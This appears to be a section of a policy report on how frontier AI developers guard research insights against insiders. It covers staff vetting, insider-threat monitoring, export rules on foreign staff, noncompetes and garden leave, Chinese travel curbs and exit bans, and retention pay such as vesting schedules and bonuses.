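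Thiergart and colleagues doubt that private vetting will be enough for SL5, and list this first among their open questions. An employer can confirm a degree and call a former manager, but it cannot search an intelligence service's files. A state that has spent years preparing a candidate will have made sure that the candidate has a real degree and a good reference. Thiergart and colleagues suggest that companies may need classified contracts, arrangements for sharing information with the government, or new legislation.

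Government clearance has also failed to stop some spies. Ana Montes spied for Cuba while working in American intelligence, and Robert Hanssen, whom RAND cites as a case of spying for money, was an FBI agent. Clearance probably deters or excludes some people who would otherwise have betrayed secrets, but its failures become famous and nobody can count the people it stopped. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe cleared staff as a more direct defence against planted operatives than compartments, though still an imperfect one. That supports using both, as well as the Task Force's insistence on pairs of people for critical operations.

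Employment law limits vetting too. Most frontier developers are headquartered in California, where an employer that uses an outside firm's investigative report must tell the candidate in writing what the inquiry covers, get written permission and let the candidate ask for a copy. Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, which works against economic espionage, told a Senate committee that these rules can prevent companies from checking for foreign influence, because a counterintelligence assessment should not go to the person it concerns. His concern is reasonable, since a real agent would learn what the investigators had found. But if the report were withheld, a candidate whom the investigators had confused with somebody else would have no chance to correct the mistake. Just Security proposes that Congress override only the procedural rules that cause the conflict, and only for defined sensitive jobs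 in AI.

### Watching for signs of a leak

Vetting relies mostly on a person's past, so companies also monitor what staff do once they have access. RAND considers a formal insider-threat programme essential from ISL3. The programme's central tool is software that learns each account's normal activity and raises an alarm when it changes. An engineer who works on image models and suddenly opens 300 documents about language-model training would stand out, even with permission to read them all.

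At ISL3, staff also label each file by sensitivity, and watermarks and tracking help the company trace a stray copy to the person who had it. Software checks outgoing messages and uploads for protected material and restricts clipboard copying and screen capture. Employees may not use removable storage or do research on their own devices. The company also monitors information passing between compartments, which can reveal that someone is collecting information they do not need.

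AI developers also have to monitor how employees use internal AI models. In most industries, a company learns who has seen sensitive information by recording who opened which file, but an internal model can produce such information on request without anyone opening a file. Just Security therefore recommends that developers log what employees ask their models and what the models answer. These logs would help investigators reconstruct a leak, but they would also hold much of the company's most sensitive research in one place, so they would need strong protection.

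These tools can't detect a conversation in a restaurant, so some of RAND's ISL4 measures are less direct. In a canary trap, the company gives different people slightly different false details and sees which one leaks. Compulsory holidays and rotation of duties, which banks also use, may expose irregularities when a colleague takes over the work. These measures don't prevent the first leak. A canary trap also requires the company to mislead its own researchers, who could spoil an experiment by acting on a false detail.

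False alarms from staff monitoring will greatly outnumber real ones. If a developer had 3,000 employees, three of whom were passing on secrets, and its software flagged 90 per cent of the guilty and 1 per cent of the innocent in a year, it would flag about 33 people, 30 of whom had done nothing wrong. Few real systems are likely to be this accurate, because researchers often do things that look unusual, such as working at night, changing projects and reading outside their field. An alarm can justify a discreet inquiry, but a company that treated it as proof would mostly punish loyal staff.

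Some of the cheapest measures don't involve surveillance. At ISL2, RAND includes training, a proper exit procedure and protected channels for whistleblowers. An hour spent telling a departing researcher what the company regards as secret might prevent an honest mistake at the next job. Whistleblower channels give employees with serious concerns an alternative to the press or a sympathetic outsider, provided that staff who know they are being watched still dare to use them. Researchers have studied whether close monitoring provokes the behaviour it aims to prevent, but the RAND experts' ratings do not cover that question.

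### Nationality and individual ties

Much of the public argument about vetting concerns foreign nationals, especially Chinese ones. There is some basis for this concern. Linwei Ding, who was convicted of stealing Google's chip secrets, is a Chinese national. A government can also pressure people through relatives who live under its control, and RAND counts threats against family members among the more extreme forms of extortion. Someone with parents in Shanghai may be more exposed to such pressure than a colleague whose whole family lives in Ohio.

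But nationality is a poor measure of that exposure. An American citizen may have parents in Shanghai too, and a Chinese citizen may have no close family left in China. Montes and Hanssen were American citizens. According to Just Security, Beijing's recruitment programmes have also targeted leading researchers with no ties to China. A company that focused on passports would overlook such people and might become less vigilant about everyone else.

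American law takes nationality into account. Under the deemed-export rule, if a company releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States, the law treats the release as an export to that person's country. Sharing a file with one employee can therefore count as an export when sharing it with a colleague does not. Chipmakers and aerospace firms have handled this for decades with technology control plans, which are written procedures governing who may see what and under which conditions. The rule is harder to apply to AI because a model may generate controlled information that nobody has stored. An employee who tests whether an unreleased model can help design a weapon might receive such information in its answer.

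On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person, including those in the United States, access to its Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models. Anthropic could not screen its users by nationality, so it suspended access worldwide and blocked its own foreign employees from using the models. The department lifted the controls on 30 June after negotiations, but only for those two models. The Information reported, according to Just Security, that officials had earlier discussed barring foreign employees of American developers from frontier models altogether, until the industry objected.

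Such a ban would affect a large part of the workforce. CSET found that about 70 per cent of leading AI researchers in the United States in July 2023 had been born or educated abroad. That group is wider than the one the export rules cover, since it includes naturalised citizens and Americans who studied overseas. MacroPolo found that 38 per cent of researchers who published at leading AI conferences, including NeurIPS 2024, had taken their first degree in China, up from 29 per cent five years earlier. These figures show how much the field depends on people from abroad, but they do not measure how many secrets such people leak or how many would leave under stricter rules.

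Just Security argues that companies should judge individuals by their ties and conduct, and cites as a model a section of the American arms export rules under which nationality alone does not bar a person from defence technology. The section allows certain transfers if the person has clearance from the host country's government, or if the employer has checked for substantive contacts with countries of concern. Those contacts include regular travel, continuing relations with the country's agents or nationals, and business or financial connections. An AI developer following this approach would scrutinise a researcher who visits a state laboratory in such a country every summer more closely than one who only holds that country's passport.

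The approach is fairer and probably more accurate, but it has weaknesses. Applicants report their own contacts, so a company will get long lists of relatives from honest people and miss the contacts that a trained agent hides. The questions will also burden people with families abroad the most, so an unfair distinction could persist. A company could reduce this problem by asking everyone at the same level of access the same questions, whatever their citizenship. The SenL scale would fit well with that because it starts from the position rather than the person.

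Vetting individuals cannot remove the legal barriers. Some jobs will still require an export licence, with a separate application for each person, and the employer must keep that person away from the controlled work until the government decides. Chinese nationals have no exception like the one for certain partner countries, and the policy under the arms-export rules is to refuse them licences. Just Security concludes that developers may have to keep Chinese staff out of some weapons-related tests. It proposes limiting the exclusion to those tests, so that the same staff could keep using frontier models for other work.

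### What governments can add

Governments can check names against intelligence records, and they may know which companies, conferences and recruiters a foreign intelligence service is currently using. Developers cannot easily get either kind of information themselves. Knowing which organisations and recruiters a foreign service uses could be as useful as checking names, because a security team that knows a consultancy is a front can warn every researcher the consultancy approaches without having to suspect any of them.

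The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued in June, ordered defence, energy and intelligence officials to form partnerships with willing AI companies within 120 days, by early October. The partnerships may include threat intelligence, help with vetting staff, joint exercises in attacking the companies' systems, and better protection for data centres, but the memorandum does not require companies to vet anyone.

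To make the vetting work within employment law, Just Security suggests that the government keep the sensitive findings and send the developer only a recommendation about a person's access. This would protect intelligence sources and keep the evidence from a suspected agent. But it would also give officials considerable influence over who works at a private company, and an employee who lost access might never learn why. Letting employees appeal to someone cleared to see the file would reduce that risk, though appeals would take time and staff.

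Security specialists disagree about how urgent government vetting is. *AI Security Priorities*, which drew on more than 20 leaders from industry, government and civil society, includes personnel vetting for access to sensitive AI among its areas for public and private cooperation. But vetting was not among the participants' ten most important priorities. Sharing information about threats and incidents came second, and partnerships between government and AI companies came sixth. Participants were ranking priorities across all of AI security, including attacks by AI agents, so this ranking does not contradict the RAND experts who put human intelligence first among threats to insights. It does suggest that threat intelligence has wider support than background checks.

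Other recent federal measures mostly concern models rather than the people who build them. The June 2026 executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* provides for a voluntary system in which developers let the government examine their most capable models before release. It mentions insider risk, but as a condition on the government's own access.

On 29 September 2026, six AI companies signed a one-page accord with the president. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) explains that the companies voluntarily accepted four layers of oversight. Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes these as controls on the models, an internal team to check that the controls work, an outside auditor, and an independent committee of the board. Staff vetting is not among them. The accord does address unauthorised access to computer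 systems, but only by the companies' own models. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop common standards, which could eventually cover staff.

In July, the House Intelligence Committee (2026) approved a bill with a stricter rule for the National Labs, the government's large research centres. The bill would withhold intelligence funding from the labs unless they denied entry to every foreign individual from a country of concern, such as China, Russia or Iran, regardless of their individual ties. The rule would not apply to AI companies' offices, but it could keep some of their researchers out of joint projects at the labs.

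## The case for limiting where staff can work and travel

Researchers who resign still remember what they learned, even after the company has collected their equipment and revoked their access. Vetting and compartmentalisation only limit how much they know. Supporters of work and travel limits therefore want the company or the government to control when and where former staff can use that knowledge. Employers do this through contracts enforced in court, and governments do it through passport and border controls.

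The case for limiting where staff can work and travel is about protecting algorithmic insights and the experience of applying them. Noncompete clauses and travel bans do little to protect model weights, because staff could still copy the files before resigning or send them abroad.

### What a delay protects

Delaying a researcher's move to a rival helps because insights lose value over time. Suppose a training method loses half its value to the rival every eight months, as others find it or something better. A researcher who joins after three months then brings 77 per cent of the original value, after six months 59 per cent, and after a year 35 per cent. The eight-month figure comes from the estimated pace of algorithmic progress, and secrets may well lose value at a different rate. A year's delay does little for a method that rivals will match within weeks, which hardly needs protection,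 or for one that stays valuable for years, which loses little in that time.

A noncompete protects practical experience better than it protects a technique that can be explained briefly. A former employee waiting to start at a rival can still reveal confidential information in conversation, and the old employer will probably never find out. But the rival learns only what can be conveyed that way, and goes without a colleague who works alongside the team when a training run fails and remembers what fixed the same fault last year.

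Limiting where staff can work may also let a company share more with them. Suppose ten people know a method and each has a 15 per cent chance of leaving for a rival each year. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one leaves is 1 − 0.85¹⁰, or about 80 per cent. If limits cut each person's chance to 5 per cent, the combined chance falls to about 40 per cent. Without the limits, the company could tell only three people if it wanted to keep the risk that low. Economists similarly argue that employers have more reason to train people who can't immediately take what they learn to a competitor, though studies of noncompetes have found drawbacks as well as benefits.

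The calculation does not account for how employees who would otherwise have left feel about staying. Keeping them improves retention, but they still have access to the company's secrets and now have a grievance.

### How the legal tools work

A noncompete clause bars a former employee from working for a competitor for a set time. If the employee takes such a job, the old employer can ask a judge for an injunction, a court order that keeps the person out of the job while the case continues. The clause may expire before the trial, so the decision on the injunction often settles the dispute. Many disputes never reach a judge. A letter from the old employer's lawyers may be enough to make the new employer withdraw its offer, so a clause can hold people back even where a court would refuse to enforce it.

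Between resigning and leaving, an employee serves a notice period, during which they are still employed, owe the company loyalty and cannot start another job. If the company puts them on garden leave, it keeps paying them but takes away their work and access. This is safer than an ordinary notice period, when someone who has decided to leave can still open files and sit in meetings. Employers may add a noncompete after the leave, and many British contracts shorten the noncompete by the time spent on leave.

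A nonsolicitation term lets people work where they like but stops them from approaching the old employer's customers or recruiting former colleagues. For an AI developer, the limit on recruiting matters more, because a team leader who leaves alone takes only what one person remembers, while a rival that also gets six of the team acquires something close to a working research programme. The term does not stop colleagues from applying on their own initiative, and employers may not prevent this by agreeing not to recruit from one another. In 2010 the US Justice Department made Google, Apple and several other companies abandon such agreements.

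Trade-secret law applies regardless of what the employee has signed. The company must show that the information was valuable because outsiders did not know it, that it took reasonable steps to keep it secret, and that somebody improperly obtained, disclosed or used it, or is about to. Access controls such as codewords and membership lists are evidence of reasonable steps. A judge can award damages, order the return of files and forbid the use of a method.

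Trade secret suits work much better against people who copy files, which leaves a trail, than against people who remember what they learned. A company that suspects a former researcher of rebuilding its training recipe has to prove what a competitor is doing in its secret research. The law also lets people take their general skills to a new job, and knowing how to keep a very large training run stable could be a general skill, a trade secret or both.

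Some American judges have restricted people from joining a competitor because the new job may inevitably lead them to disclose their former employer's secrets. In PepsiCo v. Redmond (1995), a federal appeals court upheld an order that kept a former PepsiCo manager out of a job at a competitor for several months, because he could hardly do that job without relying on PepsiCo's plans. The order had much the same effect as a noncompete. California's courts reject this doctrine, and the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 does not let judges restrict someone's employment merely because of what the person knows.

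### California, other states and the United Kingdom

California, where most frontier developers are based, has treated noncompetes as void since 1872, with narrow exceptions such as the sale of a business. Its courts have also struck down contract terms that bar people from recruiting former colleagues. A Californian developer can still use confidentiality agreements and trade-secret suits, and can give staff reasons to stay.

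Minnesota, North Dakota and Oklahoma also ban nearly all noncompetes. Washington, where Microsoft and Amazon are based, has enforced them only against people above an income threshold and has presumed that anything over 18 months is too long. Massachusetts generally allows up to a year and requires the employer to pay at least half the salary during that time or provide something else both sides have agreed on. Florida, by contrast, passed a law in 2025 that lets employers hold highly paid staff to noncompetes or garden leave of up to four years. A researcher who began a four-year term when OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 would be bound until November 2026.

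There is no federal ban on noncompetes. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law, adopted a rule in April 2024 that would have prohibited almost all new ones. A federal court in Texas set the rule aside that August, before it took effect, and the FTC dropped its appeal in September 2025. The commission instead began challenging individual employers whose clauses it considered unfair, starting with a pet cremation company.

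In the United Kingdom, a noncompete is void unless the employer can show that it protects a legitimate interest, such as trade secrets, and goes no further than is reasonably necessary. A judge may delete words from a clause that is too broad but will not rewrite it, so the employer could lose the whole restriction. That gives companies a reason to match the length of each noncompete to the employee's job.

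British governments have considered stricter limits on non-compete clauses. The Conservative government proposed a three-month cap in May 2023 but did not legislate, and in November 2025 its Labour successor published a paper with several options, including a cap, a complete ban and a ban for lower-paid staff. The 2023 plan would not have affected paid notice periods or garden leave, so employers could have lengthened notice periods instead. A ban for lower-paid staff would presumably not cover senior AI researchers.

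| Tool | California | Other US states | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noncompete | Void | From a ban in Minnesota to four years in Florida | Valid if reasonable |
| Garden leave | Doubtful, since most staff can resign at once | Varies; Florida's law allows up to four years | Common in senior contracts |
| Notice period | Usually none | Usually none unless the contract sets one | Often three to six months for senior staff |
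| Nonsolicitation | Mostly void | Usually valid if reasonable | Valid if reasonable |
| Trade-secret suit | Available, but knowledge alone cannot block a new job | Available; some courts accept inevitable disclosure | Available; judges can also cancel an unfair head start |

### Google DeepMind's contracts

Google DeepMind is based in London, where it can use noncompete agreements that Google could not enforce in California. According to TechSpot, former employees told Business Insider that non-managers working on the Gemini models often have six-month noncompetes, while senior researchers may have to wait a year. Some spend that time on fully paid garden leave. The former employees spoke anonymously, and their accounts do not establish how many people have such terms.

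A Google spokesperson responded that the contracts were in line with market standards and that the company used noncompetes selectively because its work was sensitive. If the company does use them selectively, that is also sensible legally, because an English judge would want to know why this particular researcher had to wait this long.

The best-known critic is Nando de Freitas, a former DeepMind director now at Microsoft. In March 2025 he wrote that DeepMind employees contacted him every week "in despair" to ask how to escape their notice periods and noncompetes. TechRepublic's *Some AI Talent 'In Despair' Reportedly About Google DeepMind's Noncompete Rules* (2025) reports that he advised colleagues not to sign. De Freitas has an interest here, because Microsoft competes for the same people and some of the people who wrote to him were asking for jobs.

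Another former employee objected that no one wants to hire somebody who can't start for a year: "That's forever in AI." Start-ups in particular may not wait. But the restraint is also useful to Google because a year is so long in AI. If a rival would gain little from hiring the researcher a year sooner, the researcher would lose little by waiting, and Google would have little reason to pay for the delay.

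Garden leave is coercive, but the employee is paid. The salary removes the hardship that an unpaid noncompete can cause. Because the company gets no work for the money, it has a reason to reserve long leave for people whose knowledge is worth the cost. However, the employee cannot decline the money and start the new job. The salary also does not replace a year of practice or the chance to join a start-up early, and a researcher who returns after twelve months will find models they have never worked on.

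Some DeepMind staff have considered moving to California, which in 2023 extended its ban on noncompete agreements to those made elsewhere. Moving may not be certain to free them, since an English court could still try to enforce an English contract. None of these accounts measures whether the clauses kept people at DeepMind or kept its methods secret.

### Reported travel curbs in China

Chinese employers can also use noncompetes, for up to two years and with monthly compensation. China differs in that the state has reportedly begun to restrict the movements of AI specialists at private companies. Much of what outsiders know about this comes from unnamed people who spoke to American news organisations.

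In early 2025, officials in Beijing, Shanghai and Zhejiang province warned leading AI researchers and executives not to visit the United States. GZERO Media's *China warns AI executives over US travel*, which summarises a Wall Street Journal report, describes this as advice rather than a ban. The officials feared that travellers might reveal China's research progress, or that the United States might detain them as leverage in negotiations. Keeping someone at home for these reasons is a secrecy measure, even if the person has no plans to emigrate.

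DeepSeek employees began handing in their passports soon after the company released its R1 model in January 2025, according to The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms*. The formal reason was that their work could expose them to state or commercial secrets. Chinese state companies have long held senior executives' passports, but DeepSeek is private. The Next Web adds that other private companies now collect passports, but the Bloomberg report it cites describes a requirement to get approval instead.

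Bloomberg's sources said in that May 2026 report that people doing advanced AI work at private companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, now needed official permission to travel abroad. Previously, some engineers had to report their travel plans but did not need consent. According to The Straits Times' version of the story, *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms*, officials choose people by their importance to the country, not simply by their rank or employer. The sources could not say how many people the rule covered. The industry ministry and both companies did not respond to requests for comment.

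By September, the spouses and children of certain AI and chip executives needed approval too, even for short trips, according to The Business Times' *China broadens travel curbs to encompass family of top AI talent* (2026), which is also based on Bloomberg's reporting. The rule is reportedly meant to keep know-how from leaking to the United States. Few spouses know anything about model training, so it probably works by making it harder for executives to emigrate with their families.

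China's travel curbs keep people in the country but don't stop them from changing companies. A researcher who moves from Alibaba to DeepSeek may take Alibaba's methods along. China could also lose some of the people it most wants to keep, because ambitious engineers may go abroad before they become important enough to be restricted. Hindustan Times' *China's AI entrepreneurs are trying to leave the country* describes founders who still relocate, though more discreetly, and others who arrive in Singapore with little more than an idea and build their companies there.

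### What the published rules allow

China's official texts are narrower than the reported practice. Those described here restrict what people may do with controlled technology and punish some violations with a ban on leaving the country, but none requires AI researchers in general to get approval before they travel.

The Regulation on Outbound Investment, in force since 1 July 2026, covers Chinese companies and individuals who invest abroad. Article 13, as translated in Geopolitechs' *The End of "Business Only" Overseas Expansion*, bars them from transferring prohibited technology by sending technical staff abroad, arranging for people to work overseas, giving technical guidance across borders or training people there. They need authorisation to transfer restricted technology in these ways. For example, a developer opening a laboratory in Singapore already needed permission to send restricted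 training code there, and under Article 13 it cannot avoid that requirement by sending an engineer who can recreate the code.

Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026), lawyers at the Chinese firm Han Kun, see Article 13 as a response to disguised exports that were already common. They advise AI companies to check whether overseas teams can access systems, model parameters or research environments in China. Article 13 would therefore affect some staff who never travel.

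China's Regulation on Exit and Entry Administration, known as Order 841, took effect on 15 September 2026. Under Article 4, officials may stop a Chinese citizen from leaving the country who has broken export-control or technology-trade rules and may thereby endanger China's industrial or technological security. According to National Law Review's *China Links Export Controls to Exit Bans*, Article 4 sets no maximum length for such a ban, although its bans for immigration offences last from six months to three years. American export rules, by contrast, regulate the transfer of technology rather than the movement of people as such.

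Mondaq's *In-Depth Analysis Of State Council Order No. 841* (2026) says that officials may not ban someone merely because of the person's job or employer, and must normally give written notice of the facts, the reasons and the available remedies. But it also advises companies to carry out compliance reviews before employees leave to join overseas competitors. If companies follow that advice, the order could delay such moves much as a noncompete does.

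The duty to give notice also has an exception for cases where telling the person might affect national security or a criminal investigation, according to CISTEC's *《出入国管理に関する国務院の規定》* (2026), a translation by a Japanese trade-control organisation. Since these bans already rest on a threat to technological or industrial security, officials could invoke the exception often, and someone might learn of a ban only at the airport.

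Even before Order 841, the authorities could prevent people from leaving the country. In March 2026 they reportedly imposed exit bans on two founders of Manus, an AI company that had moved from China to Singapore, while they examined its $2 billion sale to Meta. They later ordered the companies to undo the sale. CISTEC believes the new article provides a clear legal basis for such bans.

On 16 October 2026, China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 23 AI technologies to the country's list of prohibited and restricted technology exports. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) explains that, for the most capable models, exporters would need a licence for both the weights and private know-how, such as source code and methods for making training more efficient. While the list is in draft, exporters must already register transfers of the proposed technologies.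 The commerce ministry's explanation, reprinted in IT之家's *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术* (2026), names three cases that require registration: transferring ownership abroad, licensing the technology for use abroad, and passing control of its owner to a foreign party. Staff travel is not among them, though the ministry can add other cases.

The draft could still affect people through the two earlier regulations. Once a training method is on the list, sending an engineer overseas to teach it could breach Article 13, and the breach could justify an exit ban under Order 841. The ministry proposes to exempt methods that are already public, so an engineer could still discuss a published paper at a conference. It also proposes to license joint research with overseas resources automatically. According to Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), the list was still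 a proposal on 20 November, and the range of activities that exporters must register was unsettled.

Further investment rules took effect in December, giving officials more control over overseas deals. The Manus founders had hoped to join an American company through such a deal. Singh's *China tightens outbound investment rules to curb technology outflows* cites the consultancy Eurasia Group's view that the rules are partly meant to prevent the loss of critical talent.

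### Closed cities and the right to leave

The Soviet Union went much further to protect its nuclear weapons programme. From the late 1940s it housed scientists, plant workers and their families in fenced cities such as Arzamas-16. It left these cities off public maps and required a pass to enter or leave them. In return, residents had better housing, better-stocked shops and higher pay than most Soviet citizens, and many wanted to keep the fences after the Soviet Union collapsed. Because residents received these privileges along with the restrictions, we can't tell from the cities how well confinement alone would have worked.

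A researcher whom the state puts on a travel list hasn't agreed to the restriction, whereas someone who signs a noncompete has, though perhaps without much choice. Article 12 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which China has signed but not ratified, protects everyone's freedom to leave any country, including their own. Governments may restrict this freedom for national security, but each restriction must have a basis in law, be necessary and proportionate, and be the least restrictive measure that would work. Human Rights Watch argued in February 2025 that China's exit laws fail this test because they rest on vague claims about security. It was writing about restrictions on ordinary citizens' passports, but its criticism covers the 2013 exit law that Order 841 supplements.

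Chinese officials reply that foreign media have misread the order. In *New exit-entry rules facilitate lawful cross-border travel, won’t restrict normal activities* (2026), an article in the state newspaper Global Times, the National Immigration Administration says the order targets illegal activity and will not affect normal tourism, study or business. The article also quotes experts who note that the United States can refuse a passport to someone whose activities abroad seriously damage national security, and that Australia has a similar power.

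There is a serious argument for acting before a specialist leaves. Once the specialist has explained a method to a foreign laboratory, the state cannot make it secret again, even by prosecuting them if they ever return. Governments already accept this reasoning when they stop controlled equipment at the border, and many restrict what holders of official secrets may do abroad.

That argument supports Article 4 as written far better than it supports the travel list that Bloomberg's sources describe. Article 4 applies only when there is both a violation and a security risk. The reported list covers people who have not been accused of anything, as well as their children, and the published orders do not explain how officials choose the names or how anyone could appeal. Even Article 4 leaves a lot to officials' judgement. The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national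 security'* (2026) quotes Chong Ja Ian of the National University of Singapore, who thinks outsiders will learn how broadly officials interpret the article only once there are cases.

Democracies could adopt milder restraints. In the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Why Open Societies Need an AI Talent Strategy*, Alexander Yen, a doctoral student at Oxford, rejects travel bans but argues that a government which pays to train strategic talent may reasonably attach conditions, such as a cooling-off period before certain jobs, repayment of the funding, or reports on later employment. A researcher who disliked the conditions could turn down the money and remain free to leave.

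## The case for rewarding staff who stay

Researchers at a Californian developer can resign and start at a competitor the next day, because the state's courts will not enforce noncompete agreements. They will stay only while that is better for them than leaving, so supporters of incentives want the company to keep competing for its own staff with pay, shares, computing power and worthwhile work.

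Supporters of rewarding staff who stay also see a security benefit. A researcher who stays applies what they know to the company's next model, while one who leaves may take it to a rival, even if a confidentiality agreement forbids it. People who feel well treated also have less reason to sell secrets or to copy files before their last day. Noncompetes and travel bans can't reduce those motives, because they hold people who would rather be elsewhere. The argument is plausible, but nearly all the evidence for it concerns who moved and how much companies offered them, and nobody has measured how many leaks good pay prevented.

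### How each kind of pay binds

Salary does the least to keep staff, because a new employer can replace it from the first day. It is still the base that other rewards add to, and it is rising. In August 2026 Anthropic was advertising base salaries of $320,000 to $405,000 for staff software engineers (a senior grade), according to Fore's *Anthropic’s potential $2 trillion IPO could turn staff into millionaires* (2026). By November the range was $350,000 to $850,000, according to The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic IPO Could Make Hundreds Of Employees Millionaires*.

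A signing bonus encourages recruits to stay because they receive the money at the start and must repay some of it if they leave early. California has limited these repayment terms since January 2026. An employer may reclaim only the share for the unserved part of an agreed period of up to two years, and must let the recruit choose to receive the money at the end of that period instead. Someone who received a $1 million bonus with a two-year term and resigned after 18 months would owe $250,000, which a rival employer could easily cover.

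The simplest way to make a retention bonus hold existing employees to their commitment is to pay it late or in instalments, so that the company doesn't have to recover money from those who leave. In August 2025 OpenAI promised a special award to about 1,000 researchers and engineers, roughly a third of its staff, and spread the payments over eight quarters. NDTV put the awards at several million dollars for top researchers and hundreds of thousands for engineers. Staff could receive them in cash, shares or both, according to Mezha's *OpenAI to pay multi-million dollar bonuses to individual employees*.

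Shares give staff the strongest reason to stay because they vest, meaning that the employee comes to own them gradually, usually in return for continued work. Some grants are options, which let the employee buy shares later at a price fixed on the day of the grant. Mediafax's *Mii de angajați ai Anthropic au devenit milionari peste noapte* gives the example of Anthropic, whose early options had an average price of 52 cents. An employee with 10,000 of them stood to gain about $825,000 before tax when the company listed its shares at $83 in November 2026. Other grants are restricted stock units, which are promises of shares once the employee has met certain conditions.

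Employees normally keep vested shares after leaving. OpenAI's exit papers used to let the company cancel the vested shares of former employees who refused to promise never to criticise it. Terms like these make a reward work much like a restraint, because the company can take it back after the employee has earned it. OpenAI dropped the terms in May 2024, after they became public, and chief executive Sam Altman apologised.

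Shares in an unlisted company are hard to sell, so developers organise sales for their staff and can decide who takes part. In 2025 Anthropic offered to buy shares only from current and former employees who had worked there for at least two years. Each could sell up to 20 per cent of their holdings, to a maximum of $2 million, according to The Decoder's *Some Anthropic staffers are poised to become millionaires this month*. FrenchWeb's *IA : la liquidité des stock-options reconfigure la bataille des talents* describes a much larger sale in February 2026, worth up to $6 billion, which also required a minimum period of service.

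A rule like this gives someone with 20 months' service a good reason to stay another four months. Afterwards it may have the opposite effect, because the employee has cash and no longer depends on the company's success to pay for a house. Staff at OpenAI and Anthropic had together cashed out $14 billion by June 2026, according to *AI liquidity* (Wilson, 2026). In August, OpenAI bought back another $7 billion of shares from its staff at a valuation of $852 billion, according to *OpenAI rachète pour 7 milliards de dollars d'actions auprès de ses employés* (Rahmoune, 2026).

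### A four-year grant

Suppose an engineer joins a developer and receives shares worth $4 million, which vest over four years on the usual American schedule. Nothing vests until the first anniversary, called the cliff, when the engineer gets a quarter of the shares. After that, one forty-eighth of the grant vests each month.

| Engineer leaves after | Keeps, at the original share price | Forfeits, at the original share price | Forfeits, if the price has tripled |
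|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | Nothing | $4 million | $12 million |
| 12 months | $1 million | $3 million | $9 million |
| 18 months | $1.5 million | $2.5 million | $7.5 million |
| 36 months | $3 million | $1 million | $3 million |
| 48 months | $4 million | Nothing | Nothing |

After 18 months the engineer owns 18/48 of the grant, or 37.5 per cent, and would forfeit the rest by leaving. If the share price has tripled, the forfeited shares are worth $7.5 million, far more than the engineer expected from the whole grant on joining. The incentive to stay therefore rises and falls with the share price, without any decision by the company. The unvested portion also shrinks every month, so companies usually add new grants before the old one runs out.

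A rival can cancel the effect by paying the engineer $7.5 million on top of its normal offer. Meta did something like this in 2025, when some of its offers compensated recruits for shares they would lose at their old employer, according to *Big AI Lures Talent With Huge Pay*. If the rival pays in cash, the engineer can leave again at any time, but shares that vest over another four years give the engineer the same incentive to stay with the rival.

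Vesting makes leaving expensive, but it doesn't block the move as an enforceable noncompete would. A start-up with $20 million in the bank could hardly spend $7.5 million on one engineer, but Meta or Google could easily afford it. The grant is therefore least effective at preventing moves to the companies best equipped to use what the engineer knows.

The cliff only affects the first year, and several developers have given it up. OpenAI shortened its cliff from twelve months to six in April 2025 and announced in December that it would abolish the cliff altogether, according to Nusca (2025), in *Amid talent war, OpenAI ends new hire vesting restriction*. xAI reportedly made a similar change in the summer of 2025. OpenAI wanted new employees to take risks without fearing dismissal before they owned any shares. In the example, an engineer who left after six months would now keep $500,000. According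 to Carta's *OpenAI Eliminates the 1-Year Vesting Cliff for Employees*, OpenAI must consider missing a good recruit worse than letting one leave early with that much money. So OpenAI gave up some power to keep people in order to hire them more easily.

### The bidding of 2025

Most reports of what developers offered come from unnamed people, and some of the figures come from competitors with reasons to exaggerate. In a May 2025 Reuters story carried by Gulf Times, sources said OpenAI had made counteroffers to a few leading researchers who were considering Safe Superintelligence, the start-up of OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever. OpenAI offered each of them a $2 million bonus and at least $20 million in additional shares. Google DeepMind offered top researchers packages worth $20 million a year and shortened the vesting of some shares from four years to three.

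Some of the OpenAI researchers had to stay only one more year to receive the whole bonus. The delay makes a researcher's current knowledge less useful to a rival, as garden leave does, but a researcher who spends the year at work also leaves with newer methods. A retention bonus keeps a skilled person productive and postpones the loss of knowledge, which may be all the company needs if it is about to finish a model.

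Meta then made larger offers as it recruited for a new division, Superintelligence Labs, after releasing a disappointing model, Llama 4. Lutz (2025), in *Mark Zuckerberg is determined to build an AI superteam*, reports packages of up to $300 million over four years. Altman said in June that Meta had offered members of his team signing bonuses of $100 million. According to *Meta Lures Talent With Sky-High Pay*, Meta's chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, told employees that the sum was total compensation for a few leadership roles. Lutz also reports that the shares often vested immediately, but *Meta Lures Talent* describes some that depended on performance and took more than four years to vest.

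Meta hired more than 20 people from OpenAI, including Shengjia Zhao, one of the creators of ChatGPT. OpenAI made its August awards in response, according to Jacobs in *OpenAI's employee compensation dwarfs every major tech IPO*.

Ruoming Pang's case suggests that even a very large pay package may do little to keep someone. Meta hired Pang from Apple in July 2025 with an offer worth more than $200 million over several years. Outlook Business' *OpenAI Hires AI Researcher that Meta Poached from Apple* reports that the payments depended on reaching milestones. About seven months later, Pang left for OpenAI, which had been recruiting him for months, according to Dunya News' *OpenAI hires ex-Apple models head from Meta*. He had reportedly told colleagues at Meta that he was happy there. Nobody has published what OpenAI paid him or how much of Meta's money he gave up, so it is unclear whether he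 left for a higher offer or for another reason.

### Buying a company to hire its people

A developer can recruit a whole team by buying the start-up that employs it, or by paying to license the start-up's technology and hiring its staff. The founders receive money for what they have built, and their investors are less likely to object. The buyer can also pay part of the price in shares that vest over several years, so that the purchase helps to retain staff as well as recruit them.

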